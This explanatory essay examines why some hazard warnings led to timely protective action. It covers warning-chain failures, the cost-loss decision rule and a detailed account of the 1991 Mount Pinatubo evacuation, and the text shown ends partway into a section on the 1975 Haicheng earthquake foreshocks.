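# Disaster and Hazard Warnings That Led to Timely Protective Action

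## What does it mean for a warning to succeed?

A hazard warning is a notice of possible harm that reaches people while they can still act on it. Protective action is any step, before or during the hazard, that reduces harm, such as leaving a coast, closing a border or repairing software. Weather services, volcano observatories, health ministries and intelligence agencies all issue warnings, and much of the research on them concerns warnings that achieved little. Researchers speak of a warning-response gap when someone gives a usable warning in time but protective action does not follow. The term comes from the study of armed conflict, where *The Warning-Response Problem and Missed Opportunities in Preventive Diplomacy* (George and Holl, 1997) dealt with early notice of crises that diplomats might have prevented.

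*Learning from the past in moving to the future* (Coughlan de Perez, Berse and colleagues, 2022) reviews the six deadliest weather and climate disasters between 2000 and mid-2022, and six of the costliest. It concludes that weather forecasts existed before every one of them. The biggest failures came later, in telling the public and in having the means to respond.

Studying disasters alone cannot explain the gap. Even if every failure involved a muddled chain of command, that would not explain the failures if the same muddle was present when people did act. Coughlan de Perez and colleagues themselves call for research that compares disasters with non-disasters. Ikani (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, finds a similar imbalance in research on strategic surprises, such as sudden invasions. Scholars mostly study single failures, partly because successes are harder to see and often stay secret.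 One exception is a book by the political scientist Erik Dahl, which compares surprise attacks that succeeded with ones that failed. According to a review in Strategic Studies Quarterly, Dahl concludes that prevention requires precise, tactical warning and decision-makers who are receptive to it.

Studying only failures may also make the ignored warnings look better than they were. King's College London's *When and why are warnings about violent conflict heeded?* (2019) describes research by Christoph Meyer, who asked whether scholars exaggerate the quality of the warnings that leaders ignored and underrate how hard it was to know whom to believe. A memo that proved right is easy to pick out after a disaster, but beforehand it may have been in a pile with twenty that were wrong.

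### The warning chain

There are usually six steps between the first sign of danger and a family leaving its house. Someone detects a signal, interprets it as a threat, and decides to warn people or order them to act. Someone then transmits the message, the people at risk receive and understand it, and they act. Golding (2019), in *A value chain approach to optimising early warning systems*, pictures the process as peaks of expertise with valleys between them, because forecasters, officials and the public speak different professional languages. The process can fail at any step, and real disasters illustrate each kind of failure.

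- Detection: Thailand had no real-time flood warning system during the floods of 2011, which killed 813 people, as Coughlan de Perez and colleagues record.
- Interpretation: Woocher (2008), in *The Effects of Cognitive Biases on Early Warning*, describes how people judge an event's likelihood by how easily they can picture it. Many observers have blamed a failure of imagination for the surprise of the 1994 genocide in Rwanda.
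- Decision: Israeli leaders received warnings before the war of October 1973. Ikani recounts that they were reluctant to mobilise, which would have hurt the economy and might have encouraged Egypt and Syria to prepare for war.
- Transmission: India warned Myanmar's government before Cyclone Nargis struck in 2008. Little of that reached the public, and 138,000 people died.
- Receipt: two days before Typhoon Haiyan reached the Philippines in 2013, the national weather service warned of a storm surge, the rise of the sea that a storm's winds drive onto land. Many residents did not know the term.
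- Action: forecasters predicted the Somali famine of 2011 months ahead and communicated the threat well. But the two largest agencies able to deliver food had already pulled out of the country, and insecurity kept others from reaching people.

Several links in a warning chain can be weak at once. After the German floods of 2021, between 29% and 35% of respondents to an online survey said that they had received no warning. Among those who had received one, 85% did not expect very severe flooding and 46% did not know what to do. Even if each of six links holds nine times in ten, independently of the others, the whole chain holds only 53% of the time (0.9 to the sixth power).

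Every link also takes up lead time, the interval between a usable warning and the arrival of the hazard, so a chain can be intact and still too slow. In northern India in June 2013, the meteorological department forecast extremely heavy rain 24 hours ahead, but the state government of Uttarakhand issued its own alert more than 30 hours after the department's. A chain can also be very short. A villager who feels the ground shake, knows what it means and runs uphill has completed all six links alone.

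### A correct forecast, a timely action, a harm prevented

A warning can count as successful because the forecast was correct, because people acted in time, or because their action prevented harm that would otherwise have happened. Warnings often meet some of these criteria but not others.

Two accounts of the American warnings before Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 hardly differ on the facts, but they judge the warnings differently because they define success differently. Ikani counts the warnings as a success because intelligence agencies described the coming invasion in detail and the Biden administration accepted what they said. On Ikani's definition, full success requires decision-makers to receive a warning in time, understand it and consider what to do, but not to stop the event. The Cipher Brief's *Why Correct Intelligence Often Fails* agrees that the forecast was right,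 but calls the episode a "Warning Paradox" because the policy response did not match the warning's urgency. The French and German governments remained unconvinced, and the head of Germany's foreign intelligence service was in Kyiv when the invasion began.

People can also take timely action without a sound forecast. A town might evacuate because of a mistaken theory about well water and escape an earthquake. The evacuation would save lives, which matters more than whether the theory was right, but it would not show that the method is reliable.

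Prevented harm is the hardest of the three to establish, because it is a difference between two numbers:

harm prevented = harm without the action − harm with the action

Investigators can observe the harm that occurred when people acted, but they can only estimate the harm that would have occurred otherwise. Suppose 10,000 people leave a town an hour before an earthquake flattens it, and nobody dies. If collapses of that kind kill 5% of the people indoors, leaving saved about 500 lives, not 10,000. If 4,000 of the residents would have gone outside anyway because they felt smaller shocks, the official warning accounts for only about 300 of those lives. A claim about lives saved therefore needs to state whether the comparison is with no action or with no warning, and give some reason to believe the death rate it uses.

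A warning's success is easier to show for some hazards than for others. A volcano erupts whether or not anyone has left, and the ash on the empty villages is decent evidence of what their inhabitants escaped. When the protective action removes the hazard, as when people repair a computer before it fails, success leaves almost no trace and can look exactly like a false alarm, a warning after which the event does not occur. The US intelligence analyst Cynthia Grabo writes of her own field in *Warning Intelligence* that "a non-event attracts no attention" and that one can rarely prove that good forecasting averted a disaster.

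According to Euronews (2023), the World Meteorological Organization credits better early warning and coordinated disaster management with a large fall in casualties over half a century. That is plausible, but many countries also built sturdier houses, better roads and more hospitals over the same decades, and we can't tell from the fall in casualties alone how much each factor contributed.

### Four conditions as hypotheses

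Four conditions might plausibly explain why some warnings lead to action: clear responsibility, precedent, escalating signals, and protective action that takes little money or effort. Each is a hypothesis. Timely action without a condition would show that it is not necessary, and a failure to act in time when the condition is present would show that it is not sufficient. Testing the weaker claim that a condition improves the odds of action would require counts across many warnings, which a handful of chosen successes cannot provide.

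Clear ownership means that a known person or body has the duty and the authority to issue the warning or order the action. Monnier, Benett and colleagues, in *Warning Without Response*, list ambiguous mandates and unclear triggers among reasons governments respond slowly to signs of coming conflict. An orderly escape with nobody in charge would count against the hypothesis, as would an agency with undisputed authority that failed to act on a good warning. Because one can find somebody who gave the order after any success, ownership only counts as an explanation if laws, plans or settled practice had assigned it before the event.

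Precedent here means an earlier disaster of the same kind that the people who must act remember and have drawn rules from. It would be a weaker explanation for timely action if people acted promptly against a danger unlike any they remembered, or failed to act despite having a recent disaster and rules to guide them. Memory can even mislead people. Coughlan de Perez and colleagues found that record-breaking storms often surprised residents of places where storms are common, because past storms had not prepared them for the full range of possible storms.

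Escalating signals are observable signs that grow stronger or more frequent as the harmful event approaches. They are one kind of precursor, an observable event that tends to come before a hazard, as foreshocks precede some earthquakes. Escalation is not necessary for protective action if people act on a single sign or a calendar date, and it is not sufficient if they do nothing while the signs increase. It may also come too late to be useful. Monnier and colleagues observe that decision-makers often fail to acknowledge a threat of violence until it visibly disrupts existing work, when it is too late to prevent the violence.

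Protective action is cheap when its cost is small compared with the expected loss it prevents, a comparison that can be put into figures. Cases in which officials took a very costly measure in time, or passed up a cheap one, would count against the idea that cheapness explains timely action. Woocher reads the research on cognitive biases as suggesting that policymakers will tend to risk a greater loss later rather than accept a certain one now, which gives some reason to expect them to pass up cheap measures.

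### When does it pay to act?

Forecasters have a standard tool for this, the cost-loss rule. Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, traces the underlying model to the early twentieth century. Let C be the cost of protective action, L the loss that the action would prevent, and p the probability of the event. Someone who acts pays C whatever happens. Someone who does not act pays L if the event comes and nothing if it does not, which averages p × L. Acting is therefore the better choice when

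p × L > C, or equivalently p > C / L

If an evacuation costs 2 million and would prevent a loss of 100 million, it saves money on average when the probability of the disaster is above 2% (2 / 100). At 1%, the expected loss is 1 million, so staying is cheaper. At 5%, the expected loss is 5 million, so evacuating saves 3 million on average.

Evacuations can be worth their cost even when most are false alarms. Fifty evacuations at a probability of exactly 2% would cost 100 million in total and prevent, on average, one loss of 100 million, so they would break even with 49 false alarms. At 10%, there would still be nine false alarms for every hit, but the evacuations would save five times what they cost. Low thresholds are common in ordinary business too. Richardson collects studies that put C / L at 0.03 for drying raisins and 0.125 for gritting winter roads.

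Richardson notes that the rule makes two simplifying assumptions about its user, who can express every consequence as a number and cares only about average expense over many occasions. A mayor who has to weigh deaths against lost harvests, and may face only one eruption in a lifetime, is not in that position. The rule also needs a reliable probability. Meteorologists can check their rain forecasts against thousands of past days, but for rare hazards there may be no such record. Finally, the simple version of the rule treats the decision as a single choice, although officials can often wait for the next forecast if they give up some lead time.

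The calculation above treats costs and losses as if one party bore them all, but in practice they fall on different people. Suppose an official would answer for the full 2 million cost of a needless evacuation but would personally feel only a tenth of the 100 million loss. The official's threshold for evacuating is then 2 / 10, or 20%, ten times the town's. A rational official could therefore fail to act on a warning that would justify evacuation for the town as a whole.

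A false alarm may also make people less likely to act on the next warning. Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, added this effect to the model by assuming that compliance falls as forecasters lower the probability at which they warn. In their simplest version, the share of people who comply equals that probability, so a service that warns at 30% persuades 30% of people to act. If forecast probabilities are also spread evenly from 0 to 1, and action costs next to nothing, the benefit of warning at threshold t is proportional to t(1 − t²), which is highest at t = 1/√3, or about 58%. Their formula also gives about 58% for the evacuation above, compared with 2% under the plain rule.

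That figure depends on the equal-compliance assumption, which Roulston and Smith use because it makes the algebra tractable, so it should not be taken as advice. They call the real relationship poorly understood. With a milder loss of trust and a cost-loss ratio of 1%, their best threshold falls to about 30%. Still, the exercise shows how much the right time to warn can depend on how people respond to warnings.

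The six cases below differ widely in how long people had to act, from minutes to years.

| Case | Hazard | Lead time | Protective action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mount Pinatubo, Philippines, 1991 | Volcanic eruption | About ten weeks from the first steam explosions | Evacuation of villages, towns and a US air base |
| Haicheng, China, 1975 | Earthquake | About a day from the main burst of foreshocks | Leaving buildings for the open air |
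| Bangladesh and Odisha, India, recent decades | Tropical cyclones | Usually a few days | Evacuation to cyclone shelters |
| Simeulue, Indonesia, 2004 | Tsunami | Minutes from the earthquake | Running to high ground |
| Taiwan, 2019–2020 | COVID-19 | About three weeks from the first reports out of Wuhan to Taiwan's first confirmed case, in a traveller from that city | Health checks on arrivals, then border controls |
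| Y2K, worldwide, 1990s | Date faults in software | Years, with a fixed deadline | Repairing, replacing and testing systems |

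## How were people moved away from Mount Pinatubo before it erupted in 1991?

Mount Pinatubo, on the Philippine island of Luzon, had been quiet for about 500 years when villagers began to report earthquakes and steam. About a million people lived in the surrounding region. Some 20,000 indigenous Aeta lived on the volcano's slopes, and about 20,000 American military personnel and dependents lived at two nearby bases, Clark Air Base and Subic Bay Naval Station. No instruments monitored Pinatubo, and many residents did not know it was a volcano.

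The Philippines had an established procedure for volcanic emergencies. The Philippine Institute of Volcanology and Seismology (PHIVOLCS) issued warnings and recommended evacuations, civil-defence councils passed them down to the villages, and mayors and provincial governors decided what to do. This was more complicated at Pinatubo because three provinces met at its summit, and rival claimants disputed two of the three governorships. Punongbayan, Newhall and colleagues write in *Eruption Hazard Assessments and Warnings* that the official channels worked, but slowly. Their paper is the fullest account of the warnings and, like most of the literature on Pinatubo, was written by scientists who took part.

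### A dismissed report and a second one

On 16 July 1990 an earthquake of magnitude 7.8 struck about 100 km northeast of the volcano. Early in August a group of Aetas, led by a Catholic missionary named Sister Emma Fondevilla, told PHIVOLCS of rumbling, cracks in the ground and a landslide on the upper slopes. A PHIVOLCS team found steam in a spot long known for it, and attributed the landslide to aftershocks and heavy rain. In a memorandum, it told the governor of Zambales province that the phenomenon was "not related with any volcanic activity". Residents kept feeling earthquakes for weeks after the team left. Punongbayan and colleagues do not say whether the team's conclusion was wrong, and it is hard to see how anyone could now decide without earlier measurements for comparison.

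Villagers felt earthquakes again from the middle of March 1991. On 2 April steam explosions opened a line of new vents across the north slope, and within two days Sister Emma returned to PHIVOLCS. This time its scientists installed a seismograph 7 km from the summit, which recorded 223 small earthquakes in its first 24 hours, as Sabit, Pigtain and de la Cruz report in *The West-Side Story*. The scientists could not say whether the cause was volcanic. PHIVOLCS nevertheless took the first protective action on 7 April, when it advised everyone within 10 km of the summit to leave, and about 5,000 Aetas moved into camps.

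PHIVOLCS was also watching Taal, another restless volcano, and had few instruments to spare. It asked for help from the US Geological Survey (USGS), which kept a mobile team and a store of equipment for volcanic emergencies. Three American scientists arrived on 23 April. The joint team set up an observatory at Clark, where the US Air Force offered housing and helicopters.

### Was magma rising?

The scientists considered three explanations for the unrest. The first was hydrothermal activity, in which hot groundwater flashes into steam. They expected this to cause only shallow earthquakes and release very little sulphur dioxide, because most of the sulphur would come out as hydrogen sulphide. The second was tectonic activity, the ordinary slipping of faults. They expected this to cause earthquakes centred away from the volcano, again with little or no sulphur dioxide. The third was moving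 magma, which could cause earthquakes at various depths beneath the volcano, with or without sulphur dioxide.

By 7 May a network of radio-linked seismometers was locating the earthquakes, which fell into two clusters. One was 4 to 6 km deep, about 5 km northwest of the volcano. It was too deep to be caused by steam, but a fault could have produced it. The other was shallow, under the north flank, and any of the three explanations could account for it. Earthquake locations alone could not show which explanation was right, so the team needed to measure the gas.

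The team had trouble finding a suitable aircraft. On 13 May they took measurements from an Air Force helicopter, and although its rotor spoiled much of the signal, they detected about 500 tonnes of sulphur dioxide a day. Daag, Tubianosa and colleagues, in *Monitoring Sulfur Dioxide Emission at Mount Pinatubo*, count this as the sign that magma was involved. It ruled out the tectonic explanation and made the hydrothermal one unlikely. Over the next two weeks the measured rate rose to about 5,000 tonnes a day, and the team concluded that the magma was rising. This inference was weaker than the first, because later analysis suggested that the groundwater might have been boiling away and so absorbing less of the gas.

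The gas readings soon proved useful. On 19 May a colleague overseas, who had analysed some of the early earthquake recordings but had not seen the gas data, advised by fax that "the swarm itself is not very dangerous". The team set his advice aside, but Punongbayan and colleagues think it could have been disastrous without the gas readings, since people in the Philippines often defer to foreign experts.

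Between 28 May and 5 June, gas emission dropped sharply, which could have meant that the magma had stalled. Newhall recalls in *Volcanic Risk Mitigation that Could Have Been Derailed but Wasn't* (2021) that the drop puzzled the team, who guessed that the outer skin of the rising magma had temporarily sealed itself. Volcanologists have since learned to treat such a drop as a warning sign. Pinatubo's signals did escalate, but one of the most informative fell in the final fortnight before the eruption, and the scientists had to interpret it correctly without a precedent.

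Meanwhile, geologists were working out the volcano's eruption history. They dug charcoal out of old deposits and flew it to a laboratory in Virginia, which dated it within a week. The ages suggested that Pinatubo erupted every 500 to 1,000 years and had last done so about 500 years earlier. Every past eruption they could recognise had been large. In May they often told officials that they did not know whether Pinatubo would erupt, but that any eruption would almost certainly be big.

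### Alert levels, a probability tree and a map

The scientists could not promise to predict the eruption, so on 13 May they introduced a scale of five alert levels, adapted from schemes at other volcanoes.

| Level | Signs | Stated meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Low-level earthquakes or other unrest | No eruption imminent |
| 2 | Moderate unrest, with evidence of magma | Could eventually lead to an eruption |
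| 3 | Relatively high and increasing unrest | Eruption possible within 2 weeks if the trend continues |
| 4 | Intense unrest, including steady tremor or many low-frequency earthquakes | Eruption possible within 24 hours |
| 5 | Eruption in progress | Eruption in progress |

At alert Level 3, the scientists could no longer rule out an eruption within two weeks, and at Level 4 they could no longer rule one out within a day. Journalists and residents read these as forecasts that the volcano would erupt within that time, or exactly at the end of it. Officials also missed this distinction, but they understood that each level was more serious than the last, and civil-defence offices and military commanders drew up plans loosely tied to the levels. Only the director of PHIVOLCS, Raymundo Punongbayan, could set the level. The scheme required him to wait before lowering it, including a week before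 going from Level 4 to Level 3, because volcanoes sometimes go quiet just before they erupt.

On 17 May the team showed the head of the Office of Civil Defense and the commanders at Clark a probability tree, a diagram in which each fork is a question, such as whether the magma will reach the surface, how large the eruption will be and which way the flows will go. Each branch has a probability, and multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the chance of that outcome. The tree put the chance of deadly flows reaching Clark at about 3%, a risk that Air Force officers considered unacceptable. The scientists explained at the time that the inputs were subjective estimates. Punongbayan and colleagues worried that the numbers made their understanding look better than it was, and they do not know whether anyone used the tree in later decisions.

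A hazard map followed on 23 May. It showed the dangers from pyroclastic flows (fast avalanches of hot ash and gas), lahars (volcanic mudflows) and falling ash. The geologists drew the limit of the pyroclastic flows by combining the furthest reach of all the past eruptions they could trace and adding a buffer of 1 to 2 km. Clark lay right at the edge of this limit. Local officials received photocopies of a hand-drawn sketch with question marks on it, while President Corazon Aquino and her cabinet received a neater version. The sketch showed that ash could fall anywhere, but the neater version confined it to two areas downwind in the usual winds.

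The evacuation zones were circles around the summit, first with a radius of 10 km and later of 20, 30 and 40 km, and did not follow the irregular outlines on the hazard map. PHIVOLCS had always used circles, few officials could read the hazard map with confidence, and a circle was easy to enlarge quickly. The regional director of civil defence said that a zone drawn with a pencil on a string would be the easiest to understand. However, some people fled when they would have been better off staying home to clear ash from their roofs, and they took up transport that others needed more.

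Convincing people of the danger was harder than mapping the hazard zones. Most people did not understand terms such as "pyroclastic flow", and residents suspected the scientists of grabbing land, spying on guerrillas and working for the American military. An advance copy of a video, *Understanding Volcanic Hazards*, by the volcanologist Maurice Krafft, helped most. He had made it after the 1985 disaster at Nevado del Ruiz in Colombia, where officials had not understood or believed a sound warning. It showed what each hazard does to houses and people. The team played it to audiences ranging from the president to residents at village meetings and gave away perhaps 50 copies. Audiences first reacted with shock or denial, but some sceptics came round and began to plan. The scientists kept all but a short segment off television because they feared overstating the danger, a decision they later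 regretted.

### Ten days in June

This set of warnings was only a few days old when the unrest began to escalate on 3 June. The table shows each alert level, the evacuation radius in force at the time, and what people did.

| Date in 1991 | Alert level | Evacuation radius | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | None yet | 10 km | About 5,000 Aetas moved to camps |
| 13 May | 2 | 10 km | Civil-defence councils and military bases began contingency plans |
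| 5 June | 3 | 10 km | About 10,000 Aetas left their homes high on the volcano, some for the second time |
| 7 June | 4 | 20 km on the west side | Officials hurried their plans; Clark sent its hospital patients away |
| 9 June | 5 | 20 km on all sides | More Aeta villages emptied; 14,500 people left Clark the next day |
| 14 June | 5 | 30 km | Camps held 45,000 to 50,000 people by the end of the day |
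| 15 June | 5 | 40 km | People fled by road during the main eruption |

PHIVOLCS declared Level 3 because of stronger earthquakes, more ash and the drop in gas, but also because of a false report that a spine of new lava had appeared. Two days later, the earthquakes suggested that magma was very near the surface, and PHIVOLCS declared Level 4. The next morning, observers in the air confirmed that a lava dome was growing. Hardly anyone on the ground could see the dome, and no explosion came within 24 hours, so reporters complained that the prediction had failed. One military commander thought Level 4 gave him 24 hours to evacuate Clark.

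On the afternoon of 9 June, the PHIVOLCS team on the west side, which had retreated to a village 22 km from the summit, saw ash clouds billow 4 to 5 km down the slopes and mistakenly reported pyroclastic flows. An inspection from the air later found that the clouds had moved slowly and left only a thin layer of ash, but PHIVOLCS had already announced Level 5, the highest alert level, and advised everyone within 20 km to leave. About 25,000 people, mostly Aetas, had now moved to safety. The scientists also warned that pyroclastic flows could reach an evacuation camp at Ugik, and officials moved it further out.

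The evacuation of Clark Air Base on 10 June was the most politically sensitive decision, because the Philippines and the United States were still negotiating over the future of the bases. The mayor of neighbouring Angeles City accused the Americans of overreacting and causing panic.

The first large explosion, at 08:51 on 12 June, sent ash about 20 km high. A surge of hot ash nearly caught some news reporters at Ugik. The mistaken alarm had cleared the camp three days before this surge would have endangered it. More explosions followed, and scientists kept warning that the biggest was still to come. The biggest eruption began on 15 June, as Typhoon Yunya passed over, and its most powerful phase lasted more than ten hours. The pyroclastic flows covered almost exactly the area on the hazard map. At the height of the eruption, PHIVOLCS widened the circle to 40 km to include the city of Olongapo,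 but the mayor consulted geologists and decided against a risky evacuation in the dark.

### Who left, and who delayed?

Within a month of the eruption, PHIVOLCS surveyed 234 households. According to *People's Response to Eruption Warning*, by Tayag, Insauriga and colleagues, the survey team divided the area into rings (within 10 km, 10 to 20 km, and 20 to 40 km) and drew households at random from lists in each. PHIVOLCS staff and local teachers did the interviews.

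By 9 June, 71% of the respondents knew that an eruption was threatening, and by the day before the first large explosion 82% did. About 9% knew only from what they had seen for themselves, so warnings had reached roughly three-quarters of the households before 12 June. The evacuation order eventually reached 86%. Nearly all the households it missed were in the outermost ring, where officials had only hours to reach more than 331,000 people.

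| What the household did | Share of 234 |
|---|---|
| Left when and as advised | 58% |
| Left before or without an order | 11% |
| Left late | 23% |
| Left in part, or let some members go back | 6% |
| Never left | 2% |

Respondents who delayed or left someone behind gave practical reasons as well as mistaken ones. Some thought the eruption would not reach them, and some trusted their god, Apo Namalyari, to protect them. Others had no transport, or could not abandon their animals and crops at harvest time. Some farmers may have stayed because they needed the harvest to repay bank loans. One man told a newspaper, "We fear the volcano, but if we left our carabaos, we'll die." A family that had only a water buffalo and a field could lose its livelihood by evacuating.

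The survey could only reach survivors, who were more likely to have taken precautions. Tayag and colleagues consider the resulting bias insignificant because so few of the population died. That is fair for the overall percentages, but the survey still leaves out the people for whom the warning failed completely, and what happened to them is known only from informants. One group of Aetas went to board evacuation buses on 15 June, could not read the signs, got on the wrong bus twice and went back up the mountain in embarrassment to shelter in caves. Residents of the hamlet of Lomboy agreed to leave but put it off until morning, and pyroclastic flows buried their shelter that night.

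The 58% measures how many people complied, but it is weak evidence of how many left because of the warning. Households in the outer ring received their order on 14 or 15 June, after days of visible explosions, and some would surely have left anyway. The figure also calls for caution because PHIVOLCS was asking people about its own performance.

LAKAS was an Aeta organisation that worked with Sister Emma. Every respondent in its communities had received the warning, and all left promptly except one old man who chose to stay. PHIVOLCS had briefed these communities in person and shown them the Krafft video, so the survey cannot separate the effect of the organisation from that of the briefings and video.

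### Deaths, lives saved and money

Punongbayan and colleagues report between 200 and 300 deaths. *FIRE and MUD*, the research volume on Pinatubo edited by Newhall and Punongbayan, gives about 250 for the eruption and another hundred for the lahars of the following years. Newhall's later paper gives about 400 for the eruption itself. Part of the difference might be that this figure includes the later lahar deaths, which would bring the *FIRE and MUD* count to about 350, but Newhall does not say how he reached it.

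The accounts agree that the main cause of death was roofs collapsing under ash soaked by the typhoon's rain. Punongbayan and colleagues attribute about 180 deaths to roof collapse, against several tens to pyroclastic flows. They admit that they had treated ash as a nuisance, and that few of their warnings about the typhoon mentioned roofs. Newhall adds that shovelling ash off a roof during a typhoon was hardly practical, and that the large buildings where people sheltered had the widest and weakest roof spans. The warning thus worked well against pyroclastic flows, which the scientists feared most, but more people died from ashfall, which the scientists had mapped but not stressed.

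The USGS's *Benefits of Volcano Monitoring Far Outweigh Costs* (1997) estimates that the warning saved at least 5,000 lives and possibly as many as 20,000. Punongbayan and colleagues write that more than 20,000 of those who fled "escaped certain death". Their claim describes what would have happened if everyone had stayed on the upper slopes, where the flows would have killed nearly all of them. Without a forecast, though, some would still have left, as a few villagers did after the steam explosions in April. The USGS accepts this but believes that most Aetas would have stayed. Many might have stayed until 12 June, but it is harder to believe that nearly all of them would have remained through three days of towering explosions, so the lower figure is safer. The USGS does not show how it reached either number, and it was assessing its own programme.

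The scientific response cost less than $1.5 million, and governments and charities spent about $40 million on moving, housing and feeding people. The USGS adds $15 million for earlier research and equipment, which brings the total to about $56 million. It compares this with at least $250 million in property saved, mostly aircraft and equipment that the American military flew out or covered. In its fact sheet, the USGS describes the savings as at least five times the investment, although $250 million is about 4.5 times $56 million.

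Excluding the $15 million already spent, the response cost about $41.5 million. Under the cost-loss rule, it would pay on property alone if the chance of a large eruption exceeded about 17% (41.5 / 250). Counting 5,000 lives at $100,000 each, the lowest value the USGS mentions, raises the avoidable loss to $750 million and lowers the threshold to between 5% and 6%. By 6 June the scientists were confident that Pinatubo would erupt soon, so the chance of an eruption was well above both thresholds for the evacuations after that date.

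The $40 million does not include what evacuees lost by leaving their crops and animals. The warning failed to reach many pilots. At least 17 commercial jets flew into the drifting ash and suffered about $100 million in damage, according to ReliefWeb. Newhall blames poor communication with air traffic authorities outside the Philippines.

### How the effort could have failed

Newhall, a USGS volcanologist who worked on the response, argues that it succeeded narrowly and could have failed at many points. Some of his examples are more convincing than others.

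One is the delay over American funding. The USGS could not send its team without approval from the US Agency for International Development, whose officials at first opposed the idea and suspected the geologists of wanting money for research. Changing their minds took two weeks and telephone calls and cables from the US ambassador. The dates support Newhall's concern. If approval had taken another two weeks and the rest of the work had been delayed equally, the first gas measurement would have come on 27 May and the hazard map on 6 June, six days before the first large explosion.

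Newhall also thinks that the explosions of 12 June did much to persuade people to leave. They were spectacular, visible in clear weather, and small enough to frighten people without killing many. He writes that more Aetas would have died if Pinatubo had gone straight to its main eruption, because people were still leaving early on 15 June. The number of evacuees, excluding those from Clark, roughly doubled between 9 and 14 June, which is consistent with his view. But PHIVOLCS also widened the evacuation circle to 30 km on 14 June, so the explosions were not the only cause of the increase.

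The director, Punongbayan, was also willing to risk being wrong. He made nearly all the public statements and left out most of the uncertainty because he believed Filipinos expected scientists to know the answer. Colleagues in the field sometimes thought he was claiming more than they knew, and some considered Level 5 premature. If the volcano had gone quiet, he could have lost his job, as a Philippine weather forecaster had over a smaller error. Newhall argues that a more cautious director would have warned too late. That seems right for this eruption, but Punongbayan's boldness would have looked reckless if the magma had stopped, which Newhall says was possible until the end of May.

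The eruption could also have been larger. Later fieldwork showed that flows from some prehistoric eruptions had travelled well beyond the "worst case" on the map. Newhall estimates that a repeat of one of those eruptions might have killed several hundred thousand people, even with the evacuation circles in place. But the size of the eruption was a matter of luck, so we learn less from it about how institutions respond than we do from the funding delay.

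### The alert of 1992

Pinatubo became active again in July 1992. When a new lava dome broke the surface on 14 July, PHIVOLCS raised the alert directly from Level 3 to Level 5, because a growing dome was technically an eruption in progress. None of the scientists expected a repeat of 1991, and they kept the recommended evacuation zone at 10 km. But officials and residents associated Level 5 with the 1991 eruption.

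Tayag and colleagues surveyed 130 households living 10 to 20 km from the summit, where nobody needed to leave. Of these, 94% had heard the warning by 14 July, and 8% had received an evacuation order that PHIVOLCS never recommended. One town council ordered villages out on the night of 15 July and provided vehicles, reasoning that there was no point in waiting if another eruption like the one on 12 June was coming. A popular radio announcer said the volcano would erupt within 72 hours, falsely citing PHIVOLCS. Some people stayed away from work or school for days, and some women, children and elderly people from one community spent about three months in evacuation centres.

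The dome grew until the end of October, out of sight of the people living below, and the alert stayed at 5. Punongbayan and colleagues believe they probably lost some of the trust they had earned in 1991 as a result. In December they revised the scale. Level 4 now covered growing domes and small explosions, and Level 5 applied only to a hazardous explosive eruption with pyroclastic flows or a column rising at least 6 km above sea level. They also replaced "within 2 weeks" with "days to weeks" and "within 24 hours" with "hours to days".

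## Was the 1975 Haicheng earthquake predicted, and did the warning save lives?

At Pinatubo, scientists could measure gas and locate earthquakes for weeks while magma rose. Earthquakes on faults rarely come with that much warning, and seismologists have no reliable way to predict when a fault will slip. The famous exception is Haicheng, in northeast China's Liaoning province, where a magnitude 7.3 earthquake struck on the evening of 4 February 1975, a few hours after officials had warned people to expect one. Months later the government announced that it had predicted the earthquake and saved "untold thousands of lives".

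For almost three decades, foreign scientists could not properly check whether the earthquake had been predicted, because China kept the details secret. Kelin Wang of the Geological Survey of Canada and three colleagues then read formerly classified documents and interviewed participants for *Predicting the 1975 Haicheng Earthquake* (2006). They accepted the prediction as genuine but described it as "a blend of confusion, empirical analysis, intuitive judgment, and good luck", as quoted in *A genuine quake prediction, or inspired guesswork?* (2006).

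### A national programme to predict earthquakes

In 1966 an earthquake at Xingtai, south of Beijing, killed about 8,000 people, according to *Tangshan earthquake, 1976*. Mao Zedong then declared that China must learn to predict earthquakes. Adams explains in *The Haicheng, China, Earthquake of 4 February, 1975* that much of the population lived in simple houses that nobody could make earthquake-resistant, so it seemed more practical to get people out in time. Chinese seismologists later told Adams, "Chairman Mao told us to predict earthquakes, so we had to." China set up a State Seismological Bureau around 1970, during the Cultural Revolution, when the authorities were persecuting scientists in most other fields.

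Robin Adams, a New Zealand seismologist, toured the damaged area in September 1975 and was, as far as he knew, the first foreign seismologist to do so. He learned that Liaoning had about 250 full-time earthquake workers and some 10,000 part-time ones. The part-timers checked the level and clarity of well water, read simple meters for electric currents in the ground, and reported odd animal behaviour. Chinese scientists collected any data that might be relevant without first asking why it should precede an earthquake, and Adams could not learn of any controlled experiments on the animals. An American delegation had toured the programme in October 1974, three months before the earthquake, and described it in *Earthquake Research in China*, so the government did not invent it afterwards to explain a success.

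So many people were watching so many things that somebody was likely to find something unusual. Peng, who worked in the earthquake-precautions office of a city in the same province, recalls in *The success of the prediction of Haicheng earthquake* that strange signs appeared that winter 160 km east, 210 km south and 220 km northwest of Haicheng. Peng believes that the signs moved closer to Haicheng in the last few days before the earthquake. But investigators later traced some of the anomalies to nearby irrigation, according to Science Friday's *The Rise And Fall Of Earthquake Prediction*.

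The province also had false alarms. After a moderate earthquake on 22 December 1974, its Earthquake Office predicted another of about magnitude 5 by 5 January. Six hundred oilfield workers stayed away from their jobs, but no such earthquake came. At about the same time, a false alarm in the Yingkou area, next to Haicheng, kept people out of their houses for two days in midwinter. According to Surf Wiki, an online encyclopedia, the filling of a reservoir caused the swarm of tremors behind one of the false alarms.

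Adams thought people put up with this because Mao had made prediction a task for everyone, so they blamed themselves as well as the experts for failures. But he heard this while travelling with officials, and he evidently had doubts. Science Friday quotes him calling the volunteers' role "an elaborate social bluff" that cleverly diverted criticism from the experts.

### The foreshocks of 3 and 4 February

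The first convincing sign was a magnitude 0.4 tremor on 1 February, far too small for anyone to feel. It occurred about 20 km from a seismograph station in the foothills, which had apparently never recorded one so close. On 3 February the station recorded more tremors, all from nearly the same distance, and at 6:30 that evening their number jumped. The largest, which people felt, came at 7:51 the next morning. Adams gives its magnitude as 4.7 and Science Friday as 5.1. The main earthquake followed at 7:36 that evening, 25 hours after the jump.

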